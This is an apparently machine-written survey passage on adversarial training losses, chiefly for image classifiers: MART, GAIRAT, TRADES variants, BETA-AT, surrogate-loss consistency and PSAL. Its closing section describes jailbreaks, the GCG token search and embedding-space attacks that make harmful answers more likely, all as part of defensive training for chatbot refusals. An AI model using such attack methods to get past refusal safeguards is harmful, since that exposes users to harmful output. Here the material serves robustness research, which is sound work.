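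Some runs recovered by themselves after one unusually large weight update, so Li and colleagues tried to provoke such updates. After each epoch, they estimate how much further the loss could rise from the point where PGD stopped. If this exceeds a threshold, they add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. On runs that would otherwise have been unstable, the added noise raised average AutoAttack accuracy from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in healthy runs, while adversarial weight perturbation didn't help.

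### MART and the images a network gets wrong

An adversarially trained network misclassifies many clean images, even in its training data. An adversarial example made from such an image is odd, because the network had no correct prediction for the attacker to overturn. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, asked whether these images matter for robustness.

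They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with PGD and collected the 13% of training images that it misclassified without an attack. For comparison, they picked an equally large group that it classified correctly. They then retrained the network several times, treating one group differently each time:

- Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed lowered robust accuracy drastically. Leaving the correctly classified group unperturbed lowered it only slightly.
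- Attacking the misclassified images with FGSM instead of PGD made almost no difference. Doing the same to the correctly classified group did some harm.
- Adding a KL penalty to the loss on the misclassified images raised robust accuracy considerably. The same penalty on the correctly classified group helped less.

For misclassified images, then, the loss that the optimiser minimises seemed to matter much more than the strength of the attack. Wang and colleagues turned this into a cost called misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART). With p for the probabilities on the clean image and $\hat p$ for those on the attacked image, it is

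$$L_{\text{MART}}=\underbrace{-\log\hat p_y-\log\Big(1-\max_{k\ne y}\hat p_k\Big)}_{\text{boosted cross-entropy}}+\lambda\,(1-p_y)\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,\hat p)$$

MART multiplies the penalty by λ, whereas TRADES divides it by λ. MART's boosted cross-entropy is ordinary cross-entropy plus a second term that grows with the probability of the most likely wrong class. In the example above, where the attacked probabilities are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), ordinary cross-entropy is 0.69 and the second term adds 0.51.

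The factor $1-p_y$ shifts the penalty towards misclassified images. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 on the clean image, the factor is 0.2. If the probability is 0.2, the factor is 0.8, and the same KL divergence gets four times the weight. Wang and colleagues derived this weighting from the 0-1 loss. When the network already classifies an image correctly, an attack that changes the prediction also makes it wrong, and vice versa, so a separate stability term adds nothing. They replaced the yes-or-no condition with a smooth factor so that training could optimise it.

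MART has no separate clean loss, but the network can still lower the total loss by raising $p_y$ on clean images, because this shrinks the factor.

Unlike TRADES, MART uses an attack that maximises ordinary cross-entropy with the true label. When Wang and colleagues tried attacking the KL divergence instead, they saw no benefit. Their other tests on a ResNet-18 suggest that each part of the loss contributes:

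- Removing the factor $1-p_y$, the KL term or both lowered robust accuracy significantly. The factor helped throughout training, while the KL term mainly reduced overfitting after epoch 80.
- Replacing boosted cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy lowered robust accuracy throughout.
- Computing the boosted cross-entropy on clean images led to severe overfitting late in training.

The test that removed the factor is harder to interpret than the others. The factor is always below 1, so removing it also strengthens the whole penalty, which could explain some of the change. Wang and colleagues also applied the weighted penalty to a growing, randomly chosen share of the training images, and robustness rose steadily. They saw this as support for treating misclassified images differently, but a penalty that helped all images equally could have produced the same result.

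The table compares wide residual networks on CIFAR-10. "Best" is the most robust version at any point in training, and "last" is the final one. CW is a PGD attack on a margin loss.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | CW, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.30% | 52.68% | 49.31% | 50.73% |
| TRADES | 84.22% | 56.40% | 53.16% | 51.98% |
| MART | 84.17% | 58.56% | 57.39% | 54.58% |

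Under PGD-20, MART leads TRADES by 4.2 points at the end of training but by 2.2 points when each method's best checkpoint is used, so about half of the final lead comes from less overfitting. The smaller lead remains under the CW attack. With 500,000 extra unlabelled images, MART scored 65.04% under PGD-20, compared with 63.10% for a method that uses the TRADES loss, but its clean accuracy was 86.30% against 89.70%. In that comparison, MART looks more like a different trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy than a clear improvement.

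Wang and colleagues also ran the gradient-free attack SPSA, which did no better than PGD. This is only partly reassuring, because the same attack had failed to expose logit squeezing.

### Disagreement over which images to emphasise

Other researchers weight each image according to how close it is to the decision boundary. The best-known method is GAIRAT (geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training). It multiplies each image's loss by a weight that depends on a "geometry value", the number of PGD steps needed to fool the network, as *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (2023) describes. An image that the network misclassifies after one step gets a large weight, and one that it still classifies correctly after all ten gets a small weight.

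GAIRAT's reported gains shrank under stronger attacks. One likely reason is that it weights each image's entire adversarial loss. Images far from the boundary then contribute little to the parameter updates, so training does less to keep them far away. MART weights only the KL penalty for each image and leaves the boosted cross-entropy at full strength.

Some methods, such as max-margin adversarial training (MMA), do the opposite of GAIRAT. MMA gives each correctly classified image its own perturbation limit and trains on misclassified images without perturbing them. In Wang and colleagues' own comparison on CIFAR-10, MMA scored 48.33% under PGD-20, slightly above the 47.55% of ordinary PGD training, even though their experiment had suggested that leaving misclassified images unperturbed would greatly reduce robustness. MMA also changes the treatment of correctly classified images, which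 may compensate.

*A3T* (2022) objects to MART more directly. It argues that a network misclassifies an image because images of another class lie very close to it, so emphasising that image, as MART does, fills its surroundings with new samples of both classes. A3T instead perturbs such images to lower their loss, which reduces their influence on the decision boundary.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, tried to settle the question by experiment. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD, leaving misclassified images unperturbed as MMA does. They identified "boundary samples", the correctly classified images that an attack could flip with a perturbation of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual limit. Reducing or removing the perturbation on these images during training hardly changed the network's robustness but did change its clean accuracy, which was highest with a small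 perturbation. Reducing the perturbation on the remaining images made the network much less robust.

If this holds generally, both GAIRAT and its opponents have been adjusting images that matter little for robustness. But images that such a tiny change can flip are probably a small minority, whereas Wang, Zou and colleagues had compared groups of equal size, and this difference might explain part of the contrast.

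Wang, Ye and colleagues concluded that fully perturbed boundary samples complicate the decision boundary without teaching the network anything it can apply to new images. Their method uses a smaller, fixed perturbation for these samples and adds a penalty. They take two augmented versions of an image, such as two different crops, which give inputs $\dot x$ and $\ddot x$. They attack both to get $\dot x'$ and $\ddot x'$, mix the results in proportion μ, and penalise the difference between

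$$f\big(\mu\dot x'+(1-\mu)\ddot x'\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\mu f(\dot x)+(1-\mu)f(\ddot x)$$

The purpose is to let the network's internal representation change gradually as the input changes, as long as the predicted class stays the same. TRADES, by contrast, penalises any change in the output probabilities, even one that leaves the prediction safe. Wang, Ye and colleagues report that their method balances clean and robust accuracy better than four standard methods and 14 recent ones.

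### Taking the KL term apart

KL divergence is not symmetric, and TRADES adjusts both of the outputs it compares. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, worked out what this does to each one. If z and z′ are the clean and attacked logits, the KL divergence has the same gradients as the sum of

$$\frac14\sum_{j,k}p_jp_k\Big[(z_j-z_k)-(z'_j-z'_k)\Big]^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\sum_j p_j\log p'_j$$

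The squared term changes only the clean logits, with the attacked logits and the factors $p_jp_k$ held fixed, and moves the clean output towards the attacked one. The cross-entropy term changes only the attacked logits and moves them towards the clean output. The squared term may be partly why TRADES lowers clean accuracy, since it pulls a good prediction towards a worse one.

The factors $p_jp_k$ come from the network's prediction for a single image, so a misclassified image gives high weight to the wrong pairs of classes. Cui and colleagues replaced the factors with ones based on the average prediction for the image's class, and also let the squared term move the attacked logits. On CIFAR-100, the two changes raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 30.29% with TRADES to 31.91%.

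The flatness of the class averages had a much larger effect on clean accuracy. Cui and colleagues control it with a temperature, a number that divides the logits before softmax. Raising the temperature from 1 to 4 increased clean accuracy from 59.99% to 65.76%, while AutoAttack accuracy stayed between 31.3% and 31.9%. At least some of the loss in clean accuracy from KL penalties is therefore unnecessary.

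Later variants combine the same kinds of terms in new ways. *D2R* (2025) adds squared error to KL divergence, because KL divergence is very sensitive to small changes in probability and squared error captures the overall deviation. *RegMix* (2025) uses KL divergence in both directions, with unequal weights. Both report gains in robustness.

In *MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well AI systems improve machine learning methods, the model Qwen 3.6 Plus wrote a hybrid of TRADES and MART:

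$$L=\mathrm{CE}_{\text{clean}}+w\,\mathrm{CE}_{\text{adv}}+6w\,\mathrm{KL},\qquad w=1-\hat p_y$$

In this loss, the weight depends on the attacked image, so it is largest where the attack currently succeeds. The loss helped on harder problems with many classes but made training unstable on MNIST.

### Whether the trade-off is inherent

In 2018, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues gave the best-known argument that robustness must reduce accuracy. In their example, one feature of the input agrees with the label 95% of the time, and an attacker can't change it enough to matter. Many other features are only weakly related to the label, but averaging them predicts it almost perfectly. An attacker who can shift every feature slightly can reverse that average. A classifier can resist this attack by ignoring the weak features, but then it is right only 95% of the time. They proved that in this setting,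 any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

The proof doesn't depend on the training cost, so no loss could avoid the trade-off for data of this kind. It is less clear whether photographs are like this. In the example, the attack changes which label is most likely given the altered input, as it does in the striped example of Zhang and colleagues. The ideal clean classifier then fails because it predicts the label that is now most likely, while robust error is still measured against the original label.

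Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, blame the loss function instead. They assume that the correct class stays the same throughout the ball but allow its probability to vary. Mądry's loss compares the network's output at every point in the ball with the true probabilities at the centre, so it favours a constant output across the ball.

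Suppose the true probability that a picture shows a cat is 0.9 at the centre and 0.6 at some point within the attacker's reach. A network that reproduced both numbers exactly would make no avoidable mistakes, and "cat" would be its answer in both places. Yet the KL divergence between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) is 0.23, so the cost would penalise it for being right. Pang and colleagues propose comparing the network at each point x′ with the true probabilities at that same point:

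$$\mathcal R_{\text{SCORE}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{true}}(\cdot\mid x')\,\Vert\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big)\Big]$$

B(x) is the set of allowed inputs around x. The true probabilities always minimize this self-consistent robust error (SCORE), and accuracy and robustness no longer conflict under it.

Nobody knows the true probabilities around a photograph, so training can't minimise this directly. But if a proper distance replaces the KL divergence, the triangle inequality gives

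$$\big|\mathcal R_{\text{Mądry}}-C\big|\;\le\;\mathcal R_{\text{SCORE}}\;\le\;\mathcal R_{\text{Mądry}}+C$$

where C is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within each ball. Lowering Mądry's cost therefore helps at first. Once it falls below C, lowering it further pushes the lower limit on the new error upwards, because the network has become smoother than the data. Pang and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation of robust overfitting, and they reproduced the pattern in a one-dimensional example, but they do not call it conclusive.

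Plain distances trained poorly in their experiments. Squared error, $\lVert p-p'\rVert_2^2$, worked better and has a similar bound. Replacing KL divergence with it when training a ResNet-18 with TRADES on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy from 81.47% to 83.50% and left accuracy under AutoAttack about the same. With PGD training, robust accuracy improved instead, by one point.

With a larger network and a million generated training images, Pang and colleagues could also lower the weight on the penalty. Reducing it from 6 to 3 raised clean accuracy from 86.64% to 88.60% and left AutoAttack accuracy at about 61%. Zhang and colleagues, who used a smaller network and no extra images, found that every reduction in the weight lowered robust accuracy. The network and the extra images may account for some of this difference, so not all of it is evidence for squared error.

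These results show that the trade-off measured with TRADES comes partly from its loss function. But most of the gap is still unexplained. Mądry's ordinarily trained wide network reached 95.2% clean accuracy, more than six points above the best of these robust networks. Pang and colleagues accept that a trade-off remains in practice but attribute it to limited training data, which implies that the gap will close as data grows. Tsipras and colleagues' argument implies that some of it will remain if accurate classification depends on faint features that an attacker can reverse. Experiments on CIFAR-10 have not yet distinguished between these explanations, because nobody knows how the true class probabilities change within eight brightness levels of a photograph.

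## Whether attacker and defender should share one loss

In Mądry's formulation, the attacker maximizes cross-entropy and training then minimizes it. Theorists have objected to both uses. An attacker can maximize cross-entropy without causing a mistake, and a model can bring the worst-case cross-entropy close to its minimum while its robust error stays far above its own minimum. The objection to the attacker's loss applies only when there are three or more classes and can be resolved by using a different attack, but the objection to the defender's loss applies even with two classes.

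### Raising the loss without causing a mistake

A defender who minimizes an upper bound on the 0-1 loss limits the number of mistakes, but Robey and colleagues point out that an attacker who maximizes the same bound need not cause any.

Suppose there are ten classes, the first is correct, and an attacker can choose between two altered images. The network classifies one correctly, with probabilities (0.11, 0.09, 0.1, …, 0.1) and a cross-entropy of 2.21. It misclassifies the other, with probabilities (0.49, 0.51, 0, …, 0), but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore picks the harmless image. More classes make this worse, because the correct class can win with a smaller probability. With 1,000 classes, it can win with just over 0.001, which gives a loss of almost 6.9.

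This example assumes that the attacker can reach both images. Robey and colleagues also give a complete classifier that has this problem. It takes a two-dimensional input and gives three classes the scores $(-x_2,\,-x_1,\,x_1)$. The input is (0, −1), the first class is correct, and the attacker may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8.

| Attack | Perturbation | Scores | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
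|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.55 | Right |
| Highest cross-entropy | (0, 0.8) | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.97 | Right |
| Highest lead for a wrong class | (0.57, 0.57) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | 0.92 | Wrong |

The cross-entropy attack narrows the correct class's lead over both wrong classes. Only one of them has to overtake the correct class to cause a mistake, so the better attack raises the third class while lowering the second. More steps or random starts would not help the cross-entropy attack here, because it has already reached the true maximum of its loss.

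This problem does not arise with two classes. Cross-entropy is then $\log(1+e^{M})$, where $M$ is the wrong class's score minus the correct class's score, so a perturbation that maximises $M$ also maximises cross-entropy.

### Margin losses and BETA

Robey and colleagues give the attacker the margin of each wrong class j over the correct class y:

$$M_j(x+\eta)=z_j(x+\eta)-z_y(x+\eta)$$

The attacker looks for the perturbation and the wrong class that make this margin largest. If the largest margin is positive, the perturbation causes a mistake. If it is negative, no allowed perturbation can. Maximising the margin is therefore equivalent to maximising the 0-1 loss, and yet the margin has useful gradients. The defender still minimises cross-entropy:

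$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{CE}(\theta,x+\eta^*,y)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad \eta^*\in\arg\max_{\lVert\eta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\;\max_{j\ne y}M_j(x+\eta)$$

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Here the attacker and defender have different objectives, so Robey and colleagues call their formulation non-zero-sum.

The best targeted attack (BETA) keeps a separate perturbation for every wrong class. It takes T gradient steps to raise each class's margin, returning the perturbation to the allowed set after each step, and then picks the perturbation with the largest margin. BETA adversarial training (BETA-AT) updates the network's parameters on the resulting example. A smoothed variant uses the perturbations for all the wrong classes and weights each one in proportion to $e^{\mu M_j}$, where $M_j$ is the margin for class j. With μ = 2 and margins of 0.1 and −0.5,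 the weights are 0.77 and 0.23.

If both attacks find their true maxima, then for any image that an attacker can get misclassified,

$$0.69\;\le\;\mathrm{CE}(x+\eta^*)\;\le\;\max_{\lVert\eta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{CE}(x+\eta)$$

The new loss is thus a tighter upper bound on robust error than Madry's. But Madry's loss is also an upper bound, so Robey and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that the usual surrogate voids all guarantees. In practice, neither loss gives a guarantee, because gradient steps may not reach the maximum.

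Margin losses were already common in attacks. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives for a targeted attack and preferred

$$\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}z_i-z_t,\;-\kappa\Big)$$

which the attacker minimises until the target class t leads every other class by κ. AutoAttack's DLR loss is a rescaled margin, and the MultiTargeted attack of Gowal and colleagues treats each wrong class separately, much as BETA does. Their guarantee covers only linear networks. Robey and colleagues' result holds for any network, but only because it assumes that the attacker has already found the maximum.

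MMA, the max-margin method, trains with a different margin, which is the distance in pixel space from an image to the nearest point that the network misclassifies. It increases this distance by lowering the loss at that point. BETA-AT keeps the usual fixed limit ε and changes what the training attack maximises.

### BETA-AT on CIFAR-10

Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with each method at ε = 8/255 and attacked it with Auto-PGD, a component of AutoAttack. "Best" is the checkpoint that did best on held-out images, and "last" is the final one.

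| Training | Clean accuracy, best | Auto-PGD, best | Auto-PGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 43.34% | 41.33% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80% | 45.00% | 42.90% |
| BETA-AT, 5 steps | 87.02% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

With ten steps and early stopping, BETA-AT and PGD training are equally robust, though BETA-AT has 1.7 points more clean accuracy. BETA-AT's main advantage is that its robustness barely falls by the end of training. The table probably understates this advantage, because Auto-PGD overestimated the robustness of the last PGD-trained checkpoint. A plain 40-step PGD attack lowered that checkpoint's accuracy to 39.45%. No attack tested lowered the accuracy of the last ten-step BETA-AT checkpoint below 44.12%.

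They conclude that robust overfitting comes from using the wrong loss for the attacker. The experiment shows that changing the attack removes the overfitting, but the new attack also has different gradients and takes much more computation. A two-class dataset would be a good test, because cross-entropy and the 0-1 loss have the same worst perturbations there. If PGD training still overfitted, the mismatch between the two losses could not be the cause.

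On CIFAR-10, BETA targets each of the nine wrong classes, so ten steps require 90 gradient computations per image, compared with ten for PGD. Including the weight update, a training step takes about eight times as much computation as with PGD. On a dataset with 100 classes, the attack alone would need 990 gradient computations. Early-stopped PGD training reaches the same robust accuracy with far less computation.

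BETA is easier to justify as a robustness test. On nine networks from the top of the RobustBench leaderboard, 30 steps of BETA gave robust accuracies within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's and ran about five times as fast, but a targeted version of Auto-PGD with the same number of steps matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine. These results support attacking each wrong class separately more than they support BETA in particular. The networks tested were also strong, and BETA has no gradient-free component to catch a network that masks its gradients.

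### Calibration and consistency

Changing only the attack does not examine the defender's loss. BETA-AT and Mądry's cost are the same with two classes, the case in which theorists have studied the defender's loss most closely. They ask whether minimizing a worst-case surrogate loss also minimizes the robust error.

Let the labels be 1 and −1, let f(x) be the model's score, and let φ(y f(x)) be the surrogate loss. For cross-entropy, $\varphi(s)=\log(1+e^{-s})$, also called the logistic loss. If the label at x is 1 with probability q, the average loss there is

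$$q\,\varphi(f(x))+(1-q)\,\varphi(-f(x))$$

A loss is calibrated if, for every x and every q, bringing this average close enough to its minimum also brings the error at x close to its minimum. It is consistent if the same is true of the loss and error averaged over a whole data distribution. Without an attacker, and with no restriction on the model, the two properties are equivalent, so theorists can study one input at a time. The equivalence fails with an attacker, because the loss at x then depends on the scores throughout the ball around x, which overlaps the balls around other inputs. Calibration is still necessary for consistency, but it may not be sufficient.

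The earlier counterexample to convex losses, with scores just above and just below zero, also works for a single input whose label is 1 half the time. Compare two models under the logistic loss:

| Model | Worst-case loss | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 1 everywhere in the ball | 0.81 | 50% |
| Score of 0.01 at some points in the ball and −0.01 at others | 0.70 | 100% |

The second model has the lower loss, but an attacker can always make it wrong. Its loss falls to a minimum of 0.69 as the scores shrink. Every convex loss φ has this problem. When both labels are equally likely, the expected loss is the average of φ(s) and φ(−s), which is never lower than φ(0). The loss is therefore lowest for scores near zero, where a tiny change flips the prediction.

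Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, proved that this is the only obstacle. If the model can be any function, a continuous, non-increasing loss that falls towards zero is consistent under attack for every data distribution exactly when

$$\inf_s\;\tfrac12\big[\varphi(s)+\varphi(-s)\big]\;<\;\varphi(0)$$

In other words, when the label is a coin toss, committing to an answer must be cheaper than giving a score of zero.

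| Loss | Formula | Value at zero | Lowest average | Consistent under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-s})$ | 0.69 | 0.69 | No |
| Hinge | $\max(0,1-s)$ | 1 | 1 | No |
| Sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{s})$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Sigmoid shifted by 1 | $1/(1+e^{s-1})$ | 0.73 | 0.5 | Yes |
| ρ-margin, with ρ = 1 | $\min(1,\max(0,1-s))$ | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

The sigmoid shows that avoiding convexity is not enough. A loss that meets the condition keeps the best scores at least a fixed distance from zero, which rules out the second model above. For the ρ-margin loss, Frank and Niles-Weed also proved that the excess robust error is at most proportional to the excess loss.

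The consistent losses are harder to train with. The ρ-margin loss equals 1 for every negative score, so misclassified examples contribute no gradient.

### Results that seem to contradict each other

The research that led to this condition contained an error and several conflicting definitions. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, studied linear models whose weight vector has length one. An attacker who can move the input by a Euclidean distance γ can lower the score by at most γ, so a mistake is possible whenever $y f(x)\le\gamma$. They proved that no convex loss is calibrated for this problem, because a convex loss favours scores near zero when the label is uncertain. The sigmoid loss and the ramp loss, which has a straight slope between two flat parts, are calibrated when shifted by a suitable amount. In one illustration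 with γ = 0.1, 1.2% of the points lay within γ of the boundary of a linear classifier trained with a shifted ramp loss, compared with 10.4% for a shifted hinge loss.

The published version also stated that calibrated losses are consistent. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) disproved this in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*. They proved that for linear models of this kind, no continuous loss, calibrated or not, is consistent for every data distribution. To demonstrate this, they placed points on a circle, flipped a quarter of the labels in one quadrant, and set γ to 0.71. The most robust linear classifier pointed at 45° and had an error of 50.0%. The hinge, logistic and ramp losses all produced classifiers at about 8°, with errors of about 52.6%, although only the ramp loss is calibrated. Bao and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion from a similar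 simulation because they miscalculated the lowest possible robust error.

Bao and colleagues then revised their paper, withdrawing the claim about consistency and correcting their definition of calibration. Their main results still held with small changes. They also added a result showing that convex losses can be calibrated for linear models if the probability of either label, given the input, is never close to one half.

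Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, dropped the restriction to linear models and again found that no convex loss is calibrated or consistent. They objected that the 0-1 loss in both earlier papers counts a score of exactly zero as a mistake whatever the label is. Under that definition, the logistic loss fails on a coin-toss label even without an attacker, contrary to the standard theory. Meunier and colleagues instead assigned a score of zero to one of the classes. They also conjectured that a family of losses that includes the shifted sigmoid is consistent, and Frank and Niles-Weed confirmed this a year later.

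That confirmation doesn't contradict the theorem that no continuous loss is consistent, because the two results cover different sets of models. The scores of a linear model of fixed length can't be set separately at each point, so improving one region makes another worse, and the loss function determines the trade-off. Frank and Niles-Weed allow any function. Real networks are much more flexible than linear models but can't represent every function, so neither theorem settles what happens to them.

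### When the inconsistency matters

Awasthi and colleagues suggest that the lack of a principled loss may explain why robust accuracy is so much lower than clean accuracy, but for CIFAR-10 this seems unlikely to be the main reason. Suppose the set of models includes one that classifies every example correctly under attack by some fixed margin, along with copies of it whose scores are multiplied by ever larger numbers. The worst-case cross-entropy of these copies approaches zero. Each mistake adds at least 0.69 to the total loss, so any sequence of models that brings this loss to zero also brings the robust error to zero. Worst-case cross-entropy is therefore consistent in this case.

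Another of Awasthi and colleagues' experiments seems to show the opposite. They spread the two classes along two parallel line segments, with γ = 0.1, so that one linear classifier had no robust error. The hinge, logistic, sigmoid and ramp losses nevertheless led to robust errors of 7% to 8%. Tilting the classifier along the segments raised most points' scores, which lowered these losses even though it brought the points near the segments' inner ends within the attacker's reach. But the weight vector had a fixed length, so the models could not lower the loss by scaling up their scores, as neural networks usually can.

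Mądry's wide network already resisted PGD on every CIFAR-10 training image, so a better surrogate loss could have done little to improve its results on those images. Its mistakes came on new images. Consistency describes what happens with unlimited data, so it does not address those mistakes.

Ambiguity can still arise when every clean image has a clear label. If the balls around two images from different classes overlap, an attacker can move both images to the same point. Any classifier must give that point one set of probabilities, so the average worst-case cross-entropy for the pair is at least 0.69. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends this reasoning to many images and classes by rewriting the min-max problem over all possible classifiers as a convex one, which has a finite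 number of variables for a finite dataset. Its solution gives the lowest worst-case cross-entropy that any classifier can reach on that dataset. Considering only small groups of classes is faster and gives a valid but looser lower bound. If a trained network's loss is close to the bound, no other model could do much better on those images, while a loss far above it could be due to the training or the architecture.

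### Smooth adversarial losses

Consistency also gives no guarantee for a model whose loss is near its minimum but not at it, and training produces only such models. An $\mathcal H$-consistency bound covers them by limiting the excess robust error of each model in a chosen set $\mathcal H$, such as networks of a certain size, by a function of its excess surrogate loss. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* proves that, under mild assumptions about $\mathcal H$, no useful bound of this kind exists for worst-case convex losses or for the worst-case sigmoid.

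Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness*, built losses that do have such bounds. With two classes, let m be the clean margin y f(x) and m′ the lowest margin that an attacker can reach. If the slope of the loss Φ is never steeper than ν, the worst-case loss satisfies

$$\Phi(m')\;\le\;\Phi(m)+\nu\,(m-m')$$

The right-hand side is a smooth adversarial loss. For the logistic loss with ν = 1, if an attack lowers the margin from 2 to 0.5, the worst-case loss is 0.47 and the smooth loss is 0.13 + 1.5 = 1.63. With more classes, let Δ(x) be the list of the correct class's leads, $z_y-z_j$, over each wrong class. The loss becomes

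$$\sum_{j\ne y}\Phi(z_y-z_j)+\nu\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon}\lVert\Delta(x')-\Delta(x)\rVert_2$$

The training method based on this loss, PSAL (principled smooth adversarial loss), searches for x′ with ten steps of PGD. Like TRADES, it adds a stability penalty to the loss on the clean image, but it measures instability by differences between logits, as adversarial logit pairing did. Its attack maximises the penalty directly, which the attack in logit pairing did not.

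Awasthi, Mao and colleagues compared PSAL with a well-tuned TRADES at ε = 8/255, using the same architectures and no extra data. Each figure is an average over three runs, with TRADES before the arrow and PSAL after it.

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | 40-step PGD on a margin loss | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 84.33% → 86.07% | 55.92% → 57.12% | 55.19% → 55.66% |
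| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-20 | 85.21% → 86.71% | 57.54% → 58.68% | 56.70% → 57.13% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 85.34% → 86.63% | 57.90% → 59.01% | 57.05% → 57.46% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 60.56% → 62.25% | 31.39% → 34.11% | 29.93% → 30.63% |
| SVHN, WRN-34-20 | 93.03% → 94.31% | 61.01% → 63.12% | 57.84% → 58.08% |

PSAL does better throughout, but its lead in robustness is smaller under AutoAttack, the stronger test, than under PGD. The lead falls from 2.7 points to 0.7 on CIFAR-100 and from 2.1 to 0.2 on SVHN, where the remaining 0.2 is within the variation between runs. The gain in clean accuracy, 1.3 to 1.7 points, is more convincing. It may have little to do with the guarantee, though, since Pang and colleagues gained two points of clean accuracy by replacing the KL divergence in TRADES with a squared error. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* applies the smooth construction to cross-entropy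 and related losses and also reports higher clean and robust accuracy than TRADES.

The theoretical case against TRADES is narrower than the experimental case. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues constructed two-class problems, including one with a perfectly robust classifier, in which TRADES is inconsistent for every weight on its penalty while a smooth adversarial loss is consistent. But the models are again linear with weight vectors of length one. For such models, the smooth loss's stability penalty does not depend on the weights, so only the clean loss affects training. The smooth loss succeeds there because Φ is the ρ-margin loss, with ρ chosen to suit the problem. The experiments instead use logistic and exponential losses, which are convex.

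The general bound contains terms called minimizability gaps. A gap is the difference between the lowest average loss that a single model in $\mathcal H$ can reach and the average that would result from choosing the best model separately for every input. These gaps are hard to compute, but they vanish if some model in $\mathcal H$ has no robust error and the surrogate loss meets a similar condition. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues consider this realistic, because networks can reach 100% accuracy under attack when they train on the training and test images together. When the lowest surrogate loss is also zero, the bound reduces to

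$$\text{robust error}\;\le\;\text{average smooth loss}$$

Worst-case cross-entropy in base 2 satisfies the same inequality, so in the case where the guarantee is easiest to interpret, it is no stronger than the one Mądry's cost already has.

The loss used in the experiments also squares the distance in the penalty, which the theorem does not. The justification for squaring requires a convex problem, and training a deep network is not convex. With two classes and the CIFAR-10 settings, suppose an attack lowers the margin from 0.4 to 0, which counts as a mistake. The loss in the theorem is 0.74 + 0.40 = 1.14, above the 0-1 loss of 1. The squared version is 0.74 + 0.16 = 0.90, so it is no longer an upper bound on the robust error.

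## The min-max cost in language models

FGSM and PGD make small changes to numbers such as pixel values. They cannot alter text directly because it consists of discrete words or pieces of words, called tokens. The first layer of a language model replaces each token with a list of numbers, called its embedding, and later layers turn the embeddings into further lists, called hidden activations. Adversarial training for text usually takes its gradient steps on these numbers.

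### The fast gradient cost on word embeddings

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, applied Goodfellow's cost to networks that classify film reviews and news articles. Let s be the embeddings of all the words in a text, joined into one vector. The perturbation is

$$r=-\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2},\qquad g=\nabla_s\log p(y\mid s)$$

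The method limits the Euclidean length of r, so the step follows the gradient itself instead of its sign. Training adds the loss at s + r to the loss on the original text. A network could make the perturbation insignificant by learning very large embeddings, so Miyato and colleagues normalized the embeddings to a fixed mean and variance.

On the IMDB film reviews, the baseline had an error rate of 7.39%. Virtual adversarial training, which also used unlabelled reviews, lowered it to 5.91%. Random perturbations reduced the error less.

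Miyato and colleagues did not offer this as a defence, because a perturbed embedding corresponds to no real word and they assumed that an attacker could not reach the embedding layer. Later researchers used the same kind of perturbation to defend chatbots, hoping that resistance to perturbed embeddings would carry over to real prompts.

### Terms for refusing and for staying useful

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for prompts, called jailbreaks, that get an answer anyway. In 2024, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced R2D2, which trains a model on adversarial text found by greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search over tokens that needs about 2,570 passes through the model for each example. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturbed the embeddings instead, which takes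 20 passes.

Each training example has a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer ŷ. The inner step makes the harmful answer more likely:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}\;\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)$$

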